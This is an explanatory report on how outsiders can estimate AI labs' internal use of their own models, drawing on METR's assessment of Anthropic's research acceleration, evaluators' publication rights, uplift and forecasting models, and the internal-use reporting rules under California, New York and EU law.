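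METR itself also held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies and contested relatively few redactions, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the labs. A reader commenting on the summary wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems right for a voluntary pilot, although a careful evaluator would drop an indefensible claim anyway.

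Avoiding comparisons between the labs is a bigger loss for anyone trying to measure usage, because an evaluator with access to four labs could ask them all to count the same thing in the same way. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much deeper access to assess how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and it published its findings on November 5, 2026. Its team worked from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about fifteen staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, or roughly six months of work for one person.

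METR received data on training methods, training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's own analyses of AI speedup and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR list quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Bot Mutiny also lists headcount and AI usage. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests, as Brinsa reports.

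Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. dprkay (2026), an outsider who reworked METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, so the earlier trend would have been about 15 points a year.

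METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the ratio, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how difficulty varies among tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. According to Brinsa, METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

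The ratio also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change.

The scores of unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The scores of later internal models make that hard to maintain. There may have been both a jump and an acceleration, since dprkay found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well.

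METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the rate of progress has doubled, the increase equals the old rate, so AI would be adding 0.8 times the old rate and other causes 0.2 times. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI would be adding 0.24 times the old rate, and if it is three times as fast, 1.6 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed a lot to the speedup of late 2025, and that AI became the main cause only later. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

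There is some reason to think METR wasn't looking for a dramatic result. Mowshowitz says METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free tokens for the work. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

### What readers have to take on trust

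Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended heavily on it. The redactions covered most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld evidence includes key intermediate measures, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress, which is the improvement in a model that comes from better methods rather than more computing. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

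Outside readers can redraw the benchmark chart and try different trend lines, as dprkay did, but they can't test the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra, who makes this point, works at METR but did not work on this project or see the unredacted version.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding back Anthropic's progress. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too, so outsiders can't see which bottlenecks METR considered or how close any of them might be.

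Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Publishing everything might therefore have increased disagreement about the doubling, but readers could at least have seen what it was about.

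Readers of any evaluation have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that they should not also have to trust the evaluator's judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra thinks METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to this standard, because a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as Cotra could. The acceleration assessment falls well short. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

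Cotra also argues that publishing evidence lets labs learn from one another and lets outside scientists judge whether evaluators are competent. It is good for a lab to learn a better way to monitor agents, but it could also learn a way to speed up research, which Anthropic says it wants to prevent. The argument for letting outsiders judge the evaluators still holds, and is stronger when a team's conclusion is as uncertain as this one.

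### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much information readers can lose when a lab chooses the wording. Anthropic publicly described the speedup of its research as "not yet by a factor of 2", but its private central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible.

According to Brinsa, METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because "less than two" would have been just as accurate if the central estimate had been 1.2.

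The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a twofold threshold. METR thought the models Anthropic had on July 15 might already have crossed the early warning threshold, but it agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from them were low.

Part of the disagreement may come from different comparisons. Anthropic's August statement, as Benzinga reported, compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR's November estimate compares the rate at which models improve with the rate in an earlier period. If the rate doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would still be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

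That calculation doesn't show that the public statement was adequate, because research and model capabilities don't have to speed up by the same amount. Growth in computing power also improves models, so research may have to go more than twice as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave another figure in between, estimating a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment came out.

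METR published its criticism on November 5, about twelve weeks after the press first covered the August report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can also request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for this one. Without METR's access to the private version, readers would probably not have known that the two versions differed in this way.

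### Which results concern usage?

METR's published estimates at Anthropic mostly concern the effect of AI on research. Estimates of that effect include the overall doubling, the 1.9 from benchmarks, the 80% share credited to AI, the 1.97 from the private risk report, and the 12-fold speedup from the October Slack polls, in which staff voted with emoji reactions. METR treated the poll result as very loose evidence.

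| Information METR had | What it concerns | What readers learned |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | Effect | About twice the earlier pace |
| AI's share of the acceleration | Effect | About 80%, without the main reasons |
| Staff estimates of their own speed | Effect | About 12 times faster |
| Dates when most staff could use a model | Internal deployment | Dates for models on the benchmark chart |
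| Anthropic's AI usage | Amount | No total among the main results |
| Agents in OpenAI's July experiments | Amount | Tens of thousands launched |

The last row comes from METR's Hugging Face investigation, which published a usage figure, though for only one set of experiments. OpenAI let readers learn how many agents it had launched in those experiments, so an evaluator can sometimes publish a count without revealing how a lab trains its models.

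At Anthropic, METR had data on both headcount and AI usage, the two things outsiders most need for a bottom-up estimate. Its main results don't include a total for either. Anthropic may not have blocked a usage total, since Bot Mutiny doesn't mention usage among the subjects METR listed as redacted. METR was asking whether research had accelerated and why, so a usage total may not have helped it much.

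An outsider can't calculate how much a lab uses its own models from how much they speed up its progress. A lab might double its pace of progress with a modest number of well-chosen tasks, or use ten times as many tokens on work that barely affects its next model. To convert doubled progress into a speedup of roughly ten times in researchers' labour, Cotra has to assume how much labour, experiments and training compute each contribute. Converting that speedup into tokens would take more assumptions.

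METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and improving capabilities. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. The check could have tested Anthropic's claim that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July. It might also have shown whether the company's allocation records were good enough to support the 12% figure for AI-driven work. It would not have measured total internal usage.

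### Who controls what evaluators publish?

In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators considerable freedom, and OpenAI made a similar promise within days. Amodei wanted evaluators to be free to publish their main conclusions without edits from Anthropic. On October 13, Reuters reported, citing two people who knew about the talks, that both companies had been seeking strict control over publication until at least October 5 (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

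The labs feared that evaluators working inside them could take trade secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion included having lab staff watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two labs at once. One of Reuters' sources thought that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when the cuts are large.

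Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with an agreement that METR disclosed a week later. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, even though METR had worked with the company for years. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the team did not change any conclusions. METR had agreed to this review before Anthropic announced new terms for evaluators, and expected the terms for future work to be different.

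On October 15, Anthropic announced new terms that gave METR more access. Six METR staff would be able to use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and it has no veto over their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). METR's acceleration assessment had already been running for nine weeks before the announcement.

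| METR publication | Companies' rights | What they removed |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report* | Approve non-public details, but not the whole report | Some supporting details |
| Misalignment review, October 20 | Veto or redact any part | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November 5 | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence |

Anthropic removed nothing from the review it could have blocked entirely, but it removed a great deal from the assessment whose conclusions METR controlled. This is probably because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal risk report, while the acceleration team had months of data on how Anthropic builds its models. Giving up a veto therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will see more evidence. A veto the lab never uses can also affect a review, if evaluators leave out claims they expect the lab to reject.

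METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. That pressure may be stronger for a commercial evaluator that a lab pays, or for a new firm whose reports need Anthropic's approval. The proposed ban on evaluators working at two labs would also make usage harder to compare, because no evaluator could check whether an agent-hour means the same thing at OpenAI as at Anthropic.

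## What does the uncertainty do to forecasts of AI progress?

A forecast that allows for AI speeding up its own development needs estimates of how much labs use their models and how much that use speeds up their research. Outsiders are unsure about both. Uncertainty about usage mostly distorts their picture of the present, while the size of the speedup matters more the further ahead they try to forecast.

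### How quickly a usage figure goes out of date

If a lab's usage doubles every month, as Edelman and Emberson estimated for OpenAI's researchers, a three-month-old figure is one-eighth of current usage. In general, usage that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months.

| Usage doubles every | Growth in 1 month | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 2× | 8× | 64× |
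| 2 months | 1.4× | 2.8× | 8× |
| 6 months | 1.1× | 1.4× | 2× |

OpenAI's figure of $600 a day for the median researcher described mid-August 2026. By early December it was 16 weeks old, and nobody could tell from it alone how usage had changed since. If usage had kept doubling monthly, the median would have reached about $7,700. If it had doubled every eight weeks, which is closer to what the November figure for top researchers suggests, the median would have been $2,400. If growth had stopped once staff had switched to a new model, the median would still have been about $600.

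Delays like this have already mattered. Outsiders did not learn until September that agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for longer than people worked. By the time OpenAI published the ratio of agent running time to human working time that month, it had already reached 3.1.

A steady undercount harms a forecast less than a delay does. If OpenAI's metrics always miss a fifth of agent use, they still give the right growth rate.

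### From eight times the code to a faster researcher

Even a complete and current count of a lab's internal usage would not show how much that usage speeds up research. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its usage metrics, because tasks agents can't do take up more and more of researchers' effort and become bottlenecks.

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate "researcher uplift" from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging 8 times as much code per day as in earlier years. An uplift of 3 means that AI helps researchers as much as working 3 times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings.

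The simplest version multiplies two kinds of work together:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values people call reasonable when asked. If the amount of code rises 8-fold and AI helps with nothing else, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

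Extra code may be almost useless if the bottleneck is deciding which experiments to run. Kwa therefore also tries a more general function, in which a parameter σ sets how easily code can replace other work.

If σ is 0.5, code can't replace much, so researchers spend only 17% of their time on it when it becomes easier to produce. To explain the 8-fold rise, AI must then have made each hour of coding 23 times as productive. Researchers put the hours they save into other work, and uplift is 2.75. If σ is 2, researchers spend 83% of their time coding, AI must have made each hour of coding only 4.8 times as productive, and uplift is 2.91.

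These answers are close partly by luck. The effect of σ is roughly proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, where M is the growth in code. This expression is zero when M is about 7.4, and Anthropic's M was 8.

The answer depends much more on β, which Kwa holds fixed for simplicity while acknowledging substantial uncertainty. The simple formula gives an uplift of exactly 2 if researchers spent a third of their time coding before AI, and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

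The code itself may also have changed. AI probably helps less with high-stakes code, such as code for large experiments. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate of uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to write longer code. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a central value of 1.83 would cut Anthropic's 8-fold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08.

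Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and then more than tripled in two quarters. The argument is decent, but researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it get even longer.

Low-value code is harder to correct for. People at METR now generate code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains is nearly worthless, the 8-fold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold and the simple formula gives an uplift of only 1.6. Staff may also write more code because it has become fun. In the same METR trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%.

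The calculation also leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI makes that work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and thinks the true figure is probably above 2, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

A large gain seems likely if most of the new code was for research. But Anthropic counts everyone who contributes code, including people who build products, and product work such as improving a billing page doesn't help build the next model.

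### What would a fourfold gain mean?

Anthropic's March poll gave a higher number than Kwa's, with a median estimate of about 4 times as much output with AI as without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* works out what would follow if this meant researchers did everything four times as fast.

The poll doesn't necessarily mean that. Staff might take four times as long to do this week's tasks without AI, but they would have chosen different tasks if they didn't have it. Being four times as fast is also worth much more than having four times as many colleagues.

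Faster researchers still need chips for their experiments. Redwood Research assumes that progress in AI research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour is measured by how fast staff work. If staff work four times as fast and compute stays fixed, research becomes about 2.15 times as fast. About a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast (⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓).

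The table puts the other estimates through the same formula.

| Estimate | Researchers' speed | Pace of AI research | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's own guess | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Kwa, mixed and verbose code | 1.84–2.08 | 1.40–1.50 | 1.27–1.33 |
| Kwa, mixed code | 2.33–2.66 | 1.59–1.71 | 1.39–1.48 |
| Kwa, basic formula | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| Anthropic's poll, taken literally | 4 | 2.15 | 1.75 |

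The estimates of researchers' speed differ by a factor of 2.6, but the resulting rates of AI progress differ only by a factor of 1.5. Even so, if Redwood Research had come to believe the fourfold figure, its median estimate for automated coding would have moved from four years away to about 1.3, and its estimate for AI that matches people at AI research from five years away to about 2.5. Nearly all of this change would have come from concluding that current models were closer to automating research than it had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress afterwards.

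Redwood Research thought a true fourfold gain very unlikely and believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 times. It complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey, not even what the question was.

The exponent on labour is as uncertain as the speedup. Redwood Research regards any value from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible. A fourfold gain would multiply the overall pace by only 1.34 if the exponent were 0.3, but would more than double it if the exponent were 0.7.

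Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview implied an even lower exponent. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift the company observed, or about 40-fold if the observed figure was 4. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25 in Redwood's formula. With Redwood's own constants, doubling progress would take a 5.3-fold uplift, while Kwa gets about 3.5-fold by leaving out the part of progress that comes from larger training runs. Anthropic had not published the model behind its estimate. It may have believed that labour matters little, or it may have used "uplift" more loosely.

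Growth in compute adds to all of these figures. Kwa considers a case in which compute grows 8-fold over two years while researchers become 3.5 times as fast. Research would then move about 5.1 times as fast as before, though AI's help alone would only double its speed.

### What a tenfold error does

Suppose the pace of AI progress is proportional to the amount of useful work agents do, raised to the power 0.4, with everything else held constant. The exponent is illustrative, and nobody has measured it. If a forecaster underestimates agent labour by a factor of ten, the true pace is about 2.5 times (10^0.4) what the forecaster thinks. A milestone that seemed five years away would be about two years away.

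With an exponent of 0.3, the same tenfold error would make the estimated pace of progress wrong by a factor of 2, and with an exponent of 0.7, by a factor of 5. With 0.4, a usage figure that is three months old and eight times too low would make the pace wrong by a factor of 2.3. This assumes that useful labour grew as fast as usage, which it may not have if staff switched to a more expensive model or gave agents less important jobs.

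A rough usage count could therefore be informative if the exponent were known. METR's plausible range for Anthropic's acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, spans a factor of 2.3. A forecaster who knew the exponent was 0.4 could match that precision by knowing agent labour to within a factor of eight. But if the exponent could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, a forecaster who knew that labour had risen exactly tenfold could say only that the new pace was between 2 and 5 times the old one.

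Forecasters have had to fill this gap with assumptions. An early example is Romeo Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. The forecast projected that by the end of 2027 the leading company could use about 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of its best model at 50 times human thinking speed.

If the company gave those copies 1% of its compute instead, it could run about 170,000. With 20%, it could run 3.3 million. The illustrative exponent implies a pace about half as fast with 1% and about 1.6 times as fast with 20%, before subtracting whatever research lost from having fewer chips for experiments.

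Anthropic's AI-driven research probably used 4% to 7% of the company's total compute in one week of July 2026, which is close to Dean's 6%. The match is weak evidence about whether the scenario is on schedule, because Dean's 6% was for running far more capable models about a year and a half later.

### Why an intelligence explosion could be hard to see coming

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concluded that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI and each generation speeds up the next, may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Experts disagree about how far automation will go because they start from different assumptions, and new data often fit more than one set of them.

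Under Kwa's equations, 8 times the code gives an uplift of 2.75 if code is a poor substitute for other work (σ = 0.5) and 2.91 if it is a good one (σ = 2). A forecaster comparing the two cases in mid-2026 would have seen almost no difference. With Anthropic's later figure of 45 times the code, uplift would be 3.7 in the first case and 12.2 in the second. Uplift can never exceed 4 in the first case, however much code AI writes, but it has no limit in the second, so only the second allows an explosion.

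Neither 3.7 nor 12.2 is a good estimate for Anthropic, because the 45-fold figure may count code differently. The first case would also require AI to make each hour of coding about 550 times as productive, which is hard to believe unless most of the code comes from unsupervised agents.

Other internal data could separate these cases much earlier. With 8 times as much code, researchers would spend 17% of their time coding in the first case and 83% in the second, so an ordinary survey of working hours would distinguish them. Kwa suggests measuring this share at Anthropic. CSET's conclusion therefore holds for what the public can see but is probably too pessimistic about what a lab could find out. Even a lab would struggle to predict what happens once agents also choose the experiments, because data on coding can't show how well they would choose.

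### How much would inside information help?

Some people who follow the labs closely from outside think they miss little. On the Redwood Research blog, Buck guesses that an employee's private information is about as useful as learning now what outsiders will know in 2.5 months. The AI company staff Buck asked gave a similar median answer.

Insiders mostly know their own company's secrets and learn about competitors when everyone else does. Labs also release most models fairly soon after training them. Buck thinks that few secrets about algorithms have mattered for safety, and that most of those are now public. In this view, the most valuable inside knowledge is how companies train models to behave safely and how trustworthy their people are, and usage figures wouldn't measure either.

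This is consistent with Redwood's other post, in which one private number could move the forecast for automated coding almost three years earlier. Redwood expected the true speedup to be about 1.5, and confirming that would change little. Learning that it was 4 would change a lot, but Redwood thought that unlikely. The average value of inside information can therefore be small even when one possible finding would be very important.

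Buck's estimate is also a limited guide for other people, because Buck talks to lab researchers all the time and hears rumours. A legislator or an ordinary investor is probably further behind. Buck was also estimating how helpful the information is for making AI go well, which isn't the same as how much it improves a forecast.

A fixed delay also makes outside estimates less accurate as progress speeds up. If usage doubles monthly, it grows almost sixfold in 2.5 months. Buck expects the delay to grow near an intelligence explosion, partly because outsiders may hear less gossip.

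### Benchmarks and loss curves as substitutes

Forecasters can also measure how fast the models improve instead of estimating how much labs use them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted data it had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 for other models.

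Trends like these can survive considerable measurement errors. METR's time horizons measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but none of the variations tested changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that is the same for every model doesn't affect the growth rate, and neither does a steady undercount of usage. ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that changes with task difficulty, which might arise if METR used more skilled people for harder tasks.

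However, benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published another measure, their pretraining loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the company's results on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), acknowledging that they would give competitors a clearer view of where it stood. He wants labs to use loss as a shared basis for safety standards.

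Loss is useful to forecasters partly because a lab can measure it before finishing or releasing a model. Anthropic's charts, which Kaplan published on December 4, include three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Outsiders learned this within about five weeks, far sooner than they learned about GPT-4.

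In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's results, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity, which is equivalent to loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that produced many of the gains from reasoning, so AI progress did not necessarily become seven times as fast. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Loss also barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A forecaster relying on loss alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress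 in those years.

Two broad capability indices also don't show the sudden break from trend seen in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's December 5 hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain the discrepancy. Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, but considers it possible because OpenAI used little test data. Labs' losses also aren't directly comparable, because labs use different data and different ways of splitting text into tokens.

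### Did agents cause the acceleration?

Measures of progress can show that something changed without showing why. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation for the fall in OpenAI's loss that doesn't involve AI helping with the research. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then in early 2026 combined two years of ordinary human research with plenty of spare computing power. That fits the long flat stretch in the loss data. gw doesn't claim this explanation is definitely right, but considers it the one that others have to beat.

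A similar doubt applies to Anthropic. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that the writer has kept adding to, points out that OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in slope once, in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's also did so once, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because agents were still poor. Anthropic's speedup may therefore be the same gain from reasoning training, a year later. METR thinks AI accounts for most of Anthropic's current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the main reasons.

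Anthropic did explain one jump. In its system card for Mythos Preview, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic reports that it interviewed the people behind the model's advances and confirmed that they had worked without significant help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public. Outsiders could measure the jump but had to trust Anthropic's explanation of it.

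The cause of a speedup in AI progress matters little for a forecast of the next few months. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace. If a single improvement in training caused the speedup, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old pace. If agents caused it and the pace doubles again each year, those three years will bring fourteen years' worth (2 + 4 + 8). The two forecasts agree for the first year, so benchmarks are nearly as useful as usage figures for forecasting that year. By the time benchmarks show which forecast is right, there may be much less time to respond.

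Labs could help to separate them sooner by publishing usage figures regularly. Forecasters now have to guess the exponent. They could estimate it from several quarters of data on agent labour, research compute and model progress, counted the same way each time, but not from a single total, however accurate.

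## What do disclosure laws require labs to report about internal usage?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all cover internal use in some way. They require labs to describe risks or purposes, but none requires a lab to report the amount of internal use, whether in tokens, chip-hours or agent-workdays. Forecasters would learn most from usage figures that labs counted the same way every quarter, and no current law requires labs to produce them.

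| Rule | What a lab reports about internal use | Who receives it | How often | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the lab sets | No |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 1, 2027) | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to | No |
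| EU AI Act, through its Code of Practice | A description of how a model has been used, including to build, oversee or evaluate models | The European Commission's AI Office | When the lab puts the model on the market, with later updates | At most a summary |

### California

SB 53's main reporting duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Labs must submit a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks, roughly those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A lab can choose another schedule by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing.

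The lab summarises its own assessments, so it decides most of what goes in the summary. It could probably comply without giving any figures, by writing that staff use a new model widely, that monitors read the model's work and that the risk is low.

The amount of internal use matters in one provision of the statute, which requires each large developer to publish a framework describing, among other things, how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The statute doesn't define "extensively". When a lab releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report with the release date, intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments, but it doesn't have to disclose how long or how heavily staff had already used the model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill "does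 not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

The California Legislature exempted the quarterly internal-use summaries from the state's public records law and limited access to officials with a specific need to know. Other parts of government may not see them either, because the law lets the state forward incident reports and employees' reports to legislators, the governor and federal agencies but doesn't mention the summaries. The annual public report that starts in 2027 will cover only safety incidents.

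### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no lab has to send New York a summary yet.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) follows California's law closely but gives officials more power. The office has to agree before a lab can report less often than every three months. It can pass the summaries to other government bodies, and its annual report, which starts in 2028, may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could require usage totals without a new vote in the legislature if it decided that they would improve safety and transparency.

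Large developers also have to register their names, addresses, owners and contact people, but the statute doesn't require them to list their models. A lab that fails to send a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A thousand OpenAI researchers would use about $1 million of inference in a day, at the minimum rate implied by the company's August figures.

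New York's law does use one quantity, training compute. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting reinforcement learning, so agents that run during training can help bring a model under the law. But the threshold only determines which models are covered, and a lab doesn't have to report how far a model exceeds it.

### The European Union

The AI Act is binding, while the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for makers of general-purpose AI models to comply with it. Under the Code's Measure 7.1, a lab's report on a model must describe how the lab has used it and expects to use it, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This is the only one of the three rules that covers internal use itself and not just its risks. But the Code doesn't specify how detailed the description should be, as Charnock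 and colleagues point out, so "our engineers use it to write training code" would seem to be acceptable.

The lab must submit this report only for models it puts on the market. For a model that stays inside the lab, the AI Office mainly receives the lab's safety framework. According to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, that framework should also cover models still in development, but with a high-level description of processes.

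The Code also calls for lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, for example when its inference compute changes. Inference compute here probably means how much computing a model gets for a task, which affects what the model can do, rather than how much the lab uses the model overall. A lab that ran ten times as many copies of the same agent might not have to repeat any evaluations.

### Two months of internal use under these rules

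In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the rules: unclear scope, checks at a single point in time, and unequal information. Suppose a lab gives its staff a new model on January 4, 2027, and releases it on March 4. If staff use 10 billion tokens a day at first and usage doubles every month, they will be using about 40 billion a day by the release and will have used about 1.3 trillion in total, two thirds of them in the second month.

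The lab first has to decide which rules apply. If it takes "extensive" use to mean 15 billion tokens a day, the model qualifies after about 18 days. At 25 billion it takes about 40 days, and at 50 billion the lab releases the model without ever having used it "extensively". The state laws don't rule out any of these readings, because they don't say whether the word refers to volume, duration or how much the lab relies on the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* treats "extensive" use as the trigger for the states' obligations. This slightly overstates the problem, since the quarterly summaries don't depend on that word. In the EU, the lab might argue that both months were research and that the Act didn't apply.

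Summaries can also arrive late or quickly become outdated. If the lab sends California a summary on January 4, the next one is due in early April, a month after the release. If it files in early February instead, its assessment describes a model that staff use half as much as they will by March. At this rate of growth, a lab that chose to report every six months could increase its usage 64-fold between summaries.

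Labs also decide for themselves which changes are large enough to require an update. Usage that doubles monthly grows by only about 2.3% a day, so no single day's increase looks important.

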